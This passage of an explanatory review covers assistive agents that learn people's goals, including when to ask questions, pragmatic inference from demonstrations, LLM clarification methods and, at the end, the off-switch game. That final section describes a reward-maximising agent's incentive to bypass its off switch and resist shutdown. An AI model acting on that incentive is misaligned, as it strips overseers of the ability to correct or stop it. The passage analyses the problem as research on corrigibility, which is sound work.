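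The agent can safely do work that every possible goal requires, even if it can't be undone, because nobody will want to undo it. It should hold back steps that one goal needs and another rules out, such as the second unit of bread. How cautious it should be about those steps depends on how much is lost in repairing a mistake. Suppose the agent can redo a wrong finish at a total loss of 3. A wrong guess then leaves 7 instead of −6, and the answer to a question is worth 3(1 − p) instead of 16(1 − p). When p is 0.6, the answer's value falls from 6.4 to 1.2. If asking loses 1, it stops being worthwhile once p passes 2/3.

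Corrections also have an advantage over questions, which is that the person answers a question every time but corrects only mistakes. If a correction costs k in all, including the repair, an agent that acts on its best guess can expect to pay (1 − p)k, while an agent that asks first always pays c. When k is no larger than c, the agent should simply act and let her object. (An order to shut down is one form of objection.)

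Approximate planners may reproduce only some of this behaviour. The QMDP approximation, for example, never asks, but it does avoid steps that would make a likely goal unreachable. Fern and colleagues note that when several goals are plausible, it often leads an assistant to do nothing, which at least does no harm.

### What an active reward learner can match

An *active reward learner* is a reward-maximising agent that chooses its own questions before it freezes its belief and starts work. It can calculate the same value of information as an assistive agent, so in a simple job it asks the same question. However, it has to ask before it knows which decisions will come up.

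Suppose a job could involve any of ten decisions, each with a 10 per cent chance of arising, and each like the one above at even odds and with no neutral finish. Both agents can ask the same ten questions, and each question reduces the reward by 1. The active learner must ask before work starts, when each answer is worth 0.1 × 8, or 0.8, so it asks none. When a decision arises, it has to guess, and its expected reward is 2. The assistive agent waits until a decision arises, then asks and receives 10 − 1 = 9. On average one decision arises per job, so the assistive agent averages 7 more per job than the active learner.

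Both agents can start on the steps that the possible meals have in common. An agent whose belief is fixed at 60 per cent that the person wants the sandwich will still add the meat, but it learns nothing from what the person adds next, so it is just as unsure when those steps are done.

Holding back is the hardest behaviour to match, because a frozen agent gains nothing from a delay. It can decline a risky step, as it does when it takes the neutral finish, but it declines permanently instead of waiting until it knows more. The active learner can protect itself by finishing all its learning before it starts work, but this delays harmless steps as well as irreversible ones.

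### Questions that pay off only together

Most practical systems calculate the value of one question at a time, as if the agent had to act straight after the answer. This undervalues questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose there are four equally likely results instead of two, and the payoffs are still 10 for the right result, −6 for a wrong one and 5 for the neutral finish. Each yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining results. An agent that acts now takes the neutral finish. After one question, a guess between the two remaining results is worth only 2, so the agent would still take the neutral finish, and the question appears to be worth nothing. Two questions would identify the result and raise the reward from 5 to 10, minus 2 for asking, but an agent that looks only one question ahead never asks the first.

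The remedy is to plan the questions as a sequence. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) does this for a person who states a goal but leaves some of its requirements unsaid. It assumes that every unsaid subgoal is a *bottleneck state* in the person's own picture of the task, meaning a state that every route to the goal passes through. For example, someone who thinks the only way to the study is through the hall may not mention that the robot should go through the hall. The method tests each state by solving a version of the task that penalises passing through it, which shows whether any route avoids it. The agent can ask only about bottlenecks, and choosing which questions to ask is a separate MDP.

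*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) also treats help as a sequence of decisions. The assistant advises a person whose reward and biases are hidden from it. Each piece of advice can affect what she does and what the assistant learns about her.

This kind of planning takes a lot of computation, because each question multiplies the number of possible conversations. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how quickly people reveal their goals without being asked.

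### Assistants that watched and never asked

Fern and colleagues expected people to reveal their goals quickly, so their assistants watched and helped but could not ask questions. The researchers tested the assistants on two games, each played by 12 computer science graduate students, and on a record of real computer use.

In the first game, the player crosses a grid of 49 cells to fetch a resource such as wood, food or gold. Every cell has four doors, and the player must open one to leave, unless the assistant has already opened the right one. Opening a wrong door carries no penalty, so the assistant never has a reason to wait and always opens the door that looks most useful. In the second game, the player cooks one of eight dishes from six ingredients on two shelves. The assistant can open the shelves, fetch, mix and heat, and it can take several actions in a row before it hands back the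 turn.

The assistants started from the Boltzmann model, which treats the user as nearly rational. In the door game, one version kept adjusting its plans to the players' recorded behaviour. Another kept the original model, so it didn't have to solve the planning problem again after each round. Some versions also used *rollouts*, which estimate the value of an action by simulating what happens if the assistant helps once and the person then finishes alone.

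In the door game, the version with rollouts and an updated model saved players 55 per cent of their actions, and the version with neither saved 51 per cent. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. Even that assistant could not have saved every action, because the player always opened the first door. In the kitchen game, the assistants saved 64 per cent with rollouts and 54 per cent without. These figures compare the actions players took with the fewest they could have taken alone, so they may understate how much the assistants helped.

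The gap between the two versions in the kitchen came from how long each waited. The version without rollouts waited until one dish was much more likely than the others, while the version with rollouts started earlier. This fits the assumptions behind them. QMDP assumes that the assistant will learn the goal at the next step, which makes waiting look better than it is. A rollout assumes that the assistant will never help again, which makes waiting look worse than it is.

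Starting early was also fairly safe because Fern and colleagues had barred the assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl, which is irreversible. An exact planner would have worked out when to hold back without this ban. The ban made the approximate planners safe but also stopped them from pouring when the dish was already obvious.

The researchers then used simulated players based on the recorded behaviour to test whether looking further ahead would help. The planner sampled possible reactions to each action, updated its belief after each one and repeated this for up to three steps. In the door game this raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent, but the time per action rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen it made no significant difference. The door game result may overstate the gain, because the planner drew its samples from the same policies that controlled the simulated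 players.

Neither game included an agent that stopped learning, so the savings do not show how much the assistants gained by learning while they worked. The third test, which used 810 recorded requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders, comes closer to showing this. An existing program suggested three folders at the start of each request and never revised them, while Fern and colleagues' assistant could change its suggestions after each click.

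| Folders the program could suggest | Clicks with one prediction | Clicks with revised predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders and their parents | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Revising the suggestions reduced clicks by 2 per cent in the first case and 6 per cent in the second. The effect was small partly because the first suggestion was usually close, which left little to learn from the user's reaction. The users in this test were also simulated, and they accepted any suggestion that shortened their path. Real users may overlook a good suggestion, and an assistant that treats every refusal as evidence would then draw the wrong conclusion about what they want.

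### Language models and ambiguous requests

A person who types a request to a chatbot gives it much less behaviour to observe. Someone who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* may mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake, and the assistant has only that sentence as evidence. It can answer for the more likely film, ask which one they mean, or answer for both.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat this choice as a conversational version of the assistance game. The hidden θ is the user's intent, written as a sentence. The shared reward is how well the final result fits that intent, minus a penalty for the messages. In some conversations the assistant's first answer is final, while in others the user can correct it and the assistant tries again.

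A language model simulates the user. It is given the true intent and answers each question in one sentence, or dismisses the question if it is unrelated to that intent. The assistant's own model of the user has different instructions and usually runs on a different language model, so the assistant cannot predict the simulated user's replies just by consulting its own model.

Their method, REVOIR, needs no extra training. For each question-answering request, the assistant:

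1. lists five possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation so far;
2. drafts five questions and simulates how a user with each intent would reply;
3. updates its belief after each simulated reply, drafts an answer and estimates how good that answer would be;
4. asks the best question if the expected result, minus costs, beats answering now.

The first test used a set of ambiguous questions, with another language model marking each answer from 0 to 1. The researchers compared REVOIR with assistants that answer directly, assistants that use ReAct (a common method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions), a version that maximises information gain, and a version that asks until its uncertainty falls below a threshold. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, when the first answer was final:

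| Assistant | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Information gain, best setting | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, fewest questions | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, best setting | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| ReAct, majority vote of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Given the correct answer to rephrase | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's main advantage here is that it asks fewer questions. With about two questions, it performed nearly as well as ReAct did with nearly four. The majority vote scored highest of the assistants that had to find the answer themselves, but it processed more than three times as much text as REVOIR's best setting. REVOIR's best setting still closed less than half the gap between guessing and knowing the answer.

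When users could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions, as the arithmetic above predicts. At its loosest word limit, it asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6, and users made 1.3 corrections on average, so the total of questions and corrections fell. The total also fell at every other limit except the tightest, where REVOIR asked half as many questions but corrections pushed the total up slightly. The assistant with the uncertainty threshold asked more questions, 9.9 instead of 3.9, because its rule doesn't account for how little effort a correction takes.

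Ordinary language-model assistants did not adjust their questions so sensibly. ReAct with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when the researchers set the model's reasoning effort above low, and its answers got worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to try to write a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question. They found similar trends in the other reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions under any method. When it could expect corrections, it asked almost none except under the information-gain rule. These are small models, and more capable ones may behave differently.

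Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually avoided the choice by covering several interpretations in one long answer. For the Santa question, it listed actors from four productions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. Like the neutral finish, a catch-all answer is acceptable whatever the person meant, which makes asking less valuable. But the marking did not penalise length, so the test may overstate how useful such answers are to someone who wanted one name.

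The main tests also simplify the burden of asking questions. Messages carried no penalty until the assistant passed 100 words or the user passed 50, so a short question went unpenalised even though it interrupts someone. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did test inattentive users, who gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time. REVOIR still had the highest scores when the first answer was final, and its performance held up better than ReAct's as such replies became more frequent. However, this test did not include confident wrong answers, which would mislead the assistant rather than just leave it without new evidence.

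The users in these conversations were simulated. When nine people read some of the conversations, they agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, the human readers rejected only 8. Real users might therefore offer fewer corrections than the simulated ones, and an assistant that relies on corrections would get less help.

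The second test moved from questions to housework. In ADAPT, a benchmark that Patel and colleagues published in 2025, an assistant carries out cooking tasks in a simulated home for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of those preferences that the result satisfies. All the assistants below use the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and the figures are for user profiles that were available for training or as examples:

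| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| Trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR, one belief over whole sets of preferences | 35.0% | 2.3 |
| REVOIR, a separate belief for each preference | 51.5% | 2.0 |
| The same, with example users | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

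ReAct and the three versions of REVOIR each asked roughly two questions, but their scores ranged from 35 to 59 per cent. REVOIR did no better than ReAct when it tracked whole sets of preferences and had no examples, so the value-of-information rule alone does not explain the higher scores. Its score rose when it updated its belief about one preference at a time, and rose again when it was given examples of what other users had wanted. The best version still scored 56 per cent with new users.

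REVOIR also asked all its questions before it started cooking, because its one-step calculation could not handle questions mixed with physical actions. It then carried out a complete plan without learning anything more about the user. In this test, it was therefore an active reward learner. Its lead over the other assistants, which were free to ask while they worked, came from asking better questions and making better use of the answers.

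## How the agent interprets what people do

People's actions show an agent what they want, and people can choose actions that show it more. Someone who cooks alone picks an ingredient only for what it adds to the meal. If a robot is watching and will add ingredients too, her choice also changes what the robot believes, and so what it does next. She and the robot share a reward, so she should count both effects:

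value of an action = its own reward + the reward from what the agent does after seeing it

A person working alone can ignore the second term, but someone who knows that the agent is still learning should sometimes accept less from the first term to get more from the second.

An agent can learn more from an action if it assumes the person chose it partly to inform the agent. This is called *pragmatic inference*. A *literal* robot instead assumes that people act as if they were alone. The robot in the kitchen did this when it saw the person take bread and gave the sandwich a probability of 60 per cent, because someone who wants soup and ignores the robot still takes bread a third of the time. But if she wants soup and knows the robot is watching, she does better to take tomatoes, which aren't needed for a sandwich. A robot that expects her to reason this way can treat bread as strong evidence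 for a sandwich. The idea comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose one phrase over another.

### Giving up a little to be understood

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot expects a person to act as if alone, doing so is not always the person's best choice. Their proof uses the office supplies example, in which paperclips are worth θ and staples are worth 1 − θ. At the start, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

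A person who acts as if she were alone makes two of whichever item she prefers. If she makes two paperclips, the robot infers that θ is above 1/2, and its mean estimate of θ becomes 3/4. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, which have an expected value of 67.5, rather than 50 of each item, which are worth 50. Her own two paperclips add an expected 1.5, for an expected total of 69. The total is the same if she prefers staples.

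This works badly for people who care about both items almost equally. Suppose a person's θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she were alone. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

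To find out who should do this, compare the totals. Two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, and two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ). One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. The mixture is therefore best when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. The expected total becomes

2 × ∫ 92θ dθ (from 51/92 to 1) + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 63.73 + 5.54 = 69.27

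The gain is small, about 0.4 per cent, because even a robot that knew θ from the start would only bring the total to 69.28. People can also teach too much. If everyone with θ between 1/3 and 2/3 made one of each, the total would fall to 68.1, because many people with a clear preference would get a mixture.

The robot does not need pragmatic inference here. A literal robot that sees one of each concludes that θ is exactly 1/2, while a pragmatic robot concludes that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Both have a mean estimate of 1/2, so both make 50 of each, and the whole gain comes from what the person does.

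### Demonstrations that teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test for the same effect in a larger navigation problem. A simulated person first steers a robot around a grid, and then the robot moves on its own. Rewards depend on how close the robot is to certain points on the grid. The robot knows the positions of these points but not their values.

An expert demonstration goes straight to the place with the highest reward and stays there, which teaches the robot little about anywhere else. In one example with two good areas, the instructive demonstration visited both, and the robot inferred a reward function much closer to the true one. The program that generates instructive demonstrations chooses the path τ that maximises

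φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much of each feature the path passes through, and φ_θ is the average amount the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. The first term is the reward collected along the path. The second penalises paths that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the weight of that penalty.

The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random reward functions, with either three or ten features. They used three measures of error:

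- *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one;
- the KL divergence between the paths that each reward function predicts, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ;
- the distance between the two sets of reward values.

Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with F statistics above 962 and p below 0.0001. Such large F statistics mean that the advantage was very consistent, but not necessarily large. On the last two, the advantage was greater with three features than with ten.

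How much the robot gained also depended on how rational it expected the person to be. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her path. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different reward functions predicted the same path, so her path couldn't show the robot which one was hers. Regret was lowest when the robot expected her to make some mistakes.

The teacher in this experiment was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people also teach, in two experiments with 60 people each, recruited online. Some participants just did a task, while others did it knowing that another person would learn from watching them.

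In the first task, participants had to reach one of three goals on a small grid. Those who were teaching chose routes that ruled out the other goals early, even though arriving at a goal would have revealed which one it was. For each goal where such a route was possible, they took one in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for participants who were just doing the task.

In the second task, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or carried a penalty of two points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. The teachers made detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, learned the rewards better from the teachers' paths than from the efficient routes.

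Ho and colleagues had predicted most of this with a model in which a teacher with reward R picks a demonstration j according to how well it would inform a literal observer:

P(j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α

The number α sets how hard the teacher tries. In the first experiment, the model predicted no difference between the groups for one of the goals, but the teachers swerved towards that goal more often, in an average of 0.83 trials compared with 0.26 for the other group. The researchers suggest that the teachers swerved to show that they were heading straight for the goal, which would be a form of teaching that the model didn't predict.

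### Robots that expect to be taught

A robot that wants to exploit this teaching faces a circular problem. The person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions she would choose. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solve both halves together. They keep the Boltzmann model but change the value that the person is maximising:

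P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The robot uses this probability to update its belief, b, by Bayes' rule. Q now includes how the person's action will change that belief and what the robot will do as a result. The planner works backwards from the last step of the game, looking for a *fixed point*, where the robot's interpretation of each action matches the reason the person would have for choosing it. In this version, the person sees the robot's action before she chooses her own.

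In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. If she had wanted salad and known that the robot was watching, she would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what she wants. She does the same thing in both cases, so the whole gain here comes from the robot's interpretation.

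With four recipes, Fisac and colleagues compared a teaching person and a pragmatic robot with a person who ignores the robot's uncertainty and a robot that expects her to:

| How rational the person is | Correct meals, no teaching | Correct meals, teaching and pragmatic inference |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

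Teaching makes little difference at β = 1, because the person's actions are so noisy that they carry little information however the robot interprets them. By β = 2.5, the teaching pair does about as well as the non-teaching pair does when the person is perfectly rational.

Malik and colleagues then used their faster planning method to study larger kitchens. In their solution for the sandwich and the soup, the robot starts with meat. The person then adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. The robot can infer from her waiting that she wants a sandwich, because it knows she would have added tomatoes for soup. Adding an ingredient that both recipes need would be more likely to confuse the robot. Waiting would make no sense if she were alone, but here it loses no time, because both of them act at every step and can add the two units of bread together on the next one.

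In the comparison with IRL, where only the teaching pair always made the right meal, the person's behaviour and the robot's expectations changed together. An additional test with four recipes separates them by pairing each kind of person with robots that expected someone else. These are the shares of correct meals:

| Actual person | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational non-teacher | Robot expects a noisy non-teacher |
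|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational non-teacher | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy non-teacher | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour matters much more than the robot's model of it. With teachers, a literal robot that expected rational behaviour did as well as the pragmatic robots. The pragmatic robots outperformed only the literal robot that expected mistakes, which probably treated some deliberate signals as errors.

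These people were simulated, but in a small pilot study, 12 volunteers cooked with both kinds of robot. Each volunteer and robot had only two steps to finish the meal. The researchers told the volunteers which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would only watch. The robots did equally well with two, three or four recipes. With five, the pragmatic robot was significantly more successful, and ten of the 12 volunteers preferred it overall.

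Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary. Each volunteer cooked once with each robot at each level of difficulty, so the result for five recipes is based on 12 attempts per robot. Ten of the volunteers had a technical background. But many volunteers said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If most people teach a robot even when it isn't designed to interpret their actions as teaching, designers have more reason to build robots that interpret them that way.

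Pragmatic inference can still go wrong when several conventions are possible. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a red and a blue button, and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is to press the blue button for the blue object, but pressing it for the red object works equally well if both the person and the robot expect it. A planner that looks only for a fixed point could settle on either convention, and the person may have the other one in mind.

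### A belief that the person cannot correct

The examples so far show that a literal robot can be slow to learn. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac described a case where it cannot learn enough in time, however clearly the person acts. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. They have already stacked two. The person will place the third and the robot the fourth. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

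Suppose that the robot gives the wide shape a prior probability b. Someone acting alone who wants the wide shape must put her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could do either, so a literal robot expects her to put it at the side half the time. If the robot sees a block go to the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper bound because it assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the robot allows for mistakes, its belief rises less.

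With b = 0.2, the robot's belief that the person wants the wide shape rises to 0.4/1.2, or one third. It still assigns twice as much probability to the tall shape, so it puts its own block on top and completes that shape. If the person had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have finished it with a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape therefore gets the tall one either way. The same happens whenever b is below 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then below 1/2.

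This robot is assistive by the definitions used here, since it keeps updating its belief until the end. The problem is its model of the human. The ceiling on its belief appears whenever every good action for the true goal is also good for another goal. If k actions are best for the true goal and m actions, including those k, are best for the other, a robot that starts with belief b in the true goal cannot end up with a belief above mb/(mb + k(1 − b)) after seeing one action.

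The trap depends on the rules of the game. The robot cannot wait for more evidence, the person has only one block left, and Lazarski and Fisac exclude odd moves, such as placing a block far from the others. They note that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence in its understanding of the situation and do nothing, which would at least keep it from building the wrong shape.

#### Four levels of reasoning

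The solution is a robot that reasons through three imagined players before it acts:

1. An imagined person (H0) acts as if she were alone.
2. An imagined robot (R1) assumes that people behave like H0. It updates its belief and usually, but not always, picks the action it thinks best.
3. An imagined teacher (H2) predicts how R1 will respond to each of her actions and picks the one that works out best for her.
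4. The real robot (R3) assumes that the person behaves like H2.

With b = 0.2 and R1's rationality set to β = 1, the calculation goes as follows. If R1 sees a block at the side, it gives the wide shape a probability of one third, and it puts its own block at the side 34 per cent of the time. If it sees a block on top, it is sure of the tall shape, but it still makes the mistake of adding another block on top 12 per cent of the time. A teacher can therefore expect these rewards:

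| What the teacher wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A teacher who wants the wide shape puts her block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape puts it on top. The second choice removes the ceiling. A teacher who wants the tall shape has no preference between the two positions when she works alone, but when an unsure robot is helping, the top is safer because it leaves less doubt about what she wants. A block at the side can then come only from a teacher who wants the wide shape, so R3 becomes certain of her goal, puts its own block at the side and finishes the right shape.

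This argument depends on the imagined robot, R1, making mistakes. If R1 always took the action it thought best, it would build the tall shape whatever the teacher did. She would then have no reason to prefer either move, so her choice would carry no information. Starting the chain from someone who acts alone also helps with the problem of conventions, because that person's natural behaviour determines what each action comes to mean.

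The real person also has to be fairly consistent. Under Lazarski and Fisac's formulas, if her rationality is β = 1 and she places a block at the side, R3 assigns only a 31 per cent probability to the wide shape, so it still builds the tall one. This probability passes 50 per cent when β is a little under 3, and reaches 71 per cent at β = 5 and 95 per cent at β = 10.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if two conditions hold. First, a teacher's best actions for one goal must never be best for another. Second, after she signals her goal, the pair must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The office supplies example meets neither condition, because it has only three human actions for infinitely many values of θ, and making one of each usually loses a little reward. The proof does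 not cover cases where an action narrows down the possible goals without identifying one, and it assumes that the teacher knows what she wants.

When the conditions hold, the method needs little computation. It avoids planning over beliefs, and its running time grows with the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The experimental evidence is computed results for the two shapes, with no human participants. As the person's assumed rationality rose, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty. Even from a prior of 0.01, where the literal robot's belief can reach only 2 per cent, the pragmatic robot could become almost certain.

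### When people do not teach

A pragmatic robot assumes that people are trying to teach it, so it draws stronger conclusions from their actions than a literal robot does. It can be badly wrong if they were not teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It sees a person take the pavement. A teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed, so a pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is forbidden. But someone who isn't teaching might have taken the pavement for no particular reason, so a literal robot that started from even odds would put the chance that the grass is forbidden at only two thirds.

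The two shapes have the same structure, so they can show what is at stake. Suppose again that b = 0.2, that people make no mistakes and that the prior is accurate, so one person in five wants the wide shape. The chances of building the right shape are:

| Robot | Person teaches | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 100% | 60% |
| Literal | 80% | 80% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right for four people in five. When people act as if they were alone, the pragmatic robot is right for everyone who wants the wide shape but only half of those who want the tall shape, because the other half put their block at the side.

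Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game where the person and the robot share a reward. Let U(H, R) be the expected reward for a pair, with T for a teaching person, A for one who acts as if alone, P for the pragmatic robot and L for the literal one. Then

U(T, P) ≥ U(T, L) ≥ U(A, L) ≥ U(A, P)

Each step follows from a definition. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does. The teacher adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as someone who acts as if alone. The literal robot is the best response to people who act as if alone, so it does at least as well with them as the pragmatic robot does. A literal robot with a teacher is therefore never worse than a pragmatic robot with someone who acts as if alone.

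Which robot to build depends on whether the gain from pragmatic inference when people teach outweighs the loss when they don't. The proof of the ranking does not compare the two, so the ranking alone does not determine the choice. With the two shapes and b = 0.2, the gain and the loss are both 20 percentage points, so the pragmatic robot is better on average if more than half of people teach. If b = 0.1, more than 78 per cent must teach for it to be better on average. Above b = 1/3, both robots respond to every move in the same way, so the choice makes no difference.

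The results for the four-recipe kitchen suggest that the loss can be small. When people were rational but not teaching, the two pragmatic robots made the right meal 74 and 69 per cent of the time, and the two literal robots 70 and 67 per cent. The robot designed for these people cannot truly do worse than the others, so the gap between 74 and 70 is probably noise from the simulation. When people were noisy and not teaching, the best literal robot made the right meal 48 per cent of the time and the best pragmatic robot 41 per cent.

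#### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths people had taken across the coloured tiles in Ho and colleagues' second experiment. Each robot watched a demonstration and guessed which of eight possible reward functions was true. As the theory predicted, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with teachers, although this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as the model predicted, the pragmatic robot did better, so the real teachers must have differed from the model.

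One difference was that some people in the teaching group were hardly teaching. The model of a teacher fitted only 70.0 per cent of them better than the model of someone acting alone did. In the other group, the model of someone acting alone fitted 89.7 per cent of people better. In a simulated group where only 70 per cent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

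That does not fully explain the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot handles these departures better. The unexpected swerves in Ho and colleagues' first experiment are a small example.

Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate human model did not improve its guesses. This model was a mixture of the two earlier ones and described the teachers far better than either did alone. A model can predict people's actions well and still be poor at revealing their goals, because predicting actions requires getting the frequency of each action right, while inferring goals requires getting right how many times more often people with one goal take that action than people with another.

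Milli and Dragan show this with a small invented dataset of nine observations, in which people with two different goals choose among three actions. One model gives the observed actions four times the likelihood that its rival does. But the rival is better at recovering the goals, and gives the true ones a joint probability of 4/27, or about 0.15, against 1/8 for the first model. (The paper prints 8/81 for the rival, which would reverse the comparison, but the data it lists give 4/27.)

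One proposal is to keep the robot simple and help people to teach it. Several earlier results support this. In the office supplies example, a literal robot gets the full benefit of teaching, and in the four-recipe kitchen, a literal robot that expected rational behaviour made every meal correctly for a rational teacher. But the literal robot still gets it wrong in two cases where the person does all she can: the soup that it mistook for salad, and the two shapes when b is below 1/3.

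The test on human demonstrations also gave the person no chance to see a robot's mistake and respond, because each robot saw one complete demonstration and made one guess. In a longer task, she might notice that the robot had misunderstood and choose a clearer action next time. A pragmatic robot could then recover, but only if it did something visible before the mistake became permanent.

#### Lazarski and Fisac's reply

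Lazarski and Fisac answer the objection by using a different measure of success. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the result, whether or not its model of the human is accurate. It also avoids the overconfidence that literal robots can show.

In the two-shape example with b = 0.2, the literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, wherever they put their block. With the pragmatic robot, every user can get the shape she wants by choosing where to put her block. It fails only people who want the tall shape but put their block at the side instead of on top.

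This does not contradict the ranking that Milli and Dragan proved. If nobody teaches, the pragmatic robot builds the right shape for only 60 per cent of people, and the literal robot does so for 80 per cent. The extra control helps only someone who knows or can work out how the robot will interpret her move, and Lazarski and Fisac did not test whether people can do this. The reply is most persuasive when the same person uses the robot repeatedly. After the pragmatic robot has misread a block at the side once, she can put the next one on top. Someone who wants the wide shape from the literal robot has no better move to learn, and will keep getting the tall one until the robot's prior changes.

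## Whether the agent accepts correction and shutdown

The strongest correction a person can make is to switch the agent off. An assistive agent can treat this, like any other human action, as evidence about what the person wants. A reward-maximising agent has stopped collecting such evidence, so being switched off only prevents it from earning reward. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

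### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this decision in a single round. A robot is considering a plan that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can:

- act immediately, bypassing the off switch, which gives U;
- switch itself off, which gives 0;
- defer, meaning that it tells her the plan and waits while she either lets it go ahead, which gives U, or switches it off, which gives 0.

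A rational person allows the plan whenever U is at least 0, so the result of deferring is max(U, 0). The robot's incentive to defer is the expected value of that result minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is the value of the information in her yes or no, so it is never negative. If the robot would otherwise act, Δ is the expected harm her veto prevents. If it would otherwise switch itself off, Δ is the expected benefit it would have missed. Δ is above zero whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

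Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad. The robot therefore defers, and Δ is 6.

If the robot is certain of U, Δ is zero, because it already knows what the human will say and gains nothing by asking. It also has no reason to disable the switch, as long as she always decides correctly and asking her takes no time or effort.

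### What a fixed reward changes

Now suppose the plan is good with probability 0.9 and the payoffs are the same. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7 and deferring is worth 9, so an assistive robot still defers.

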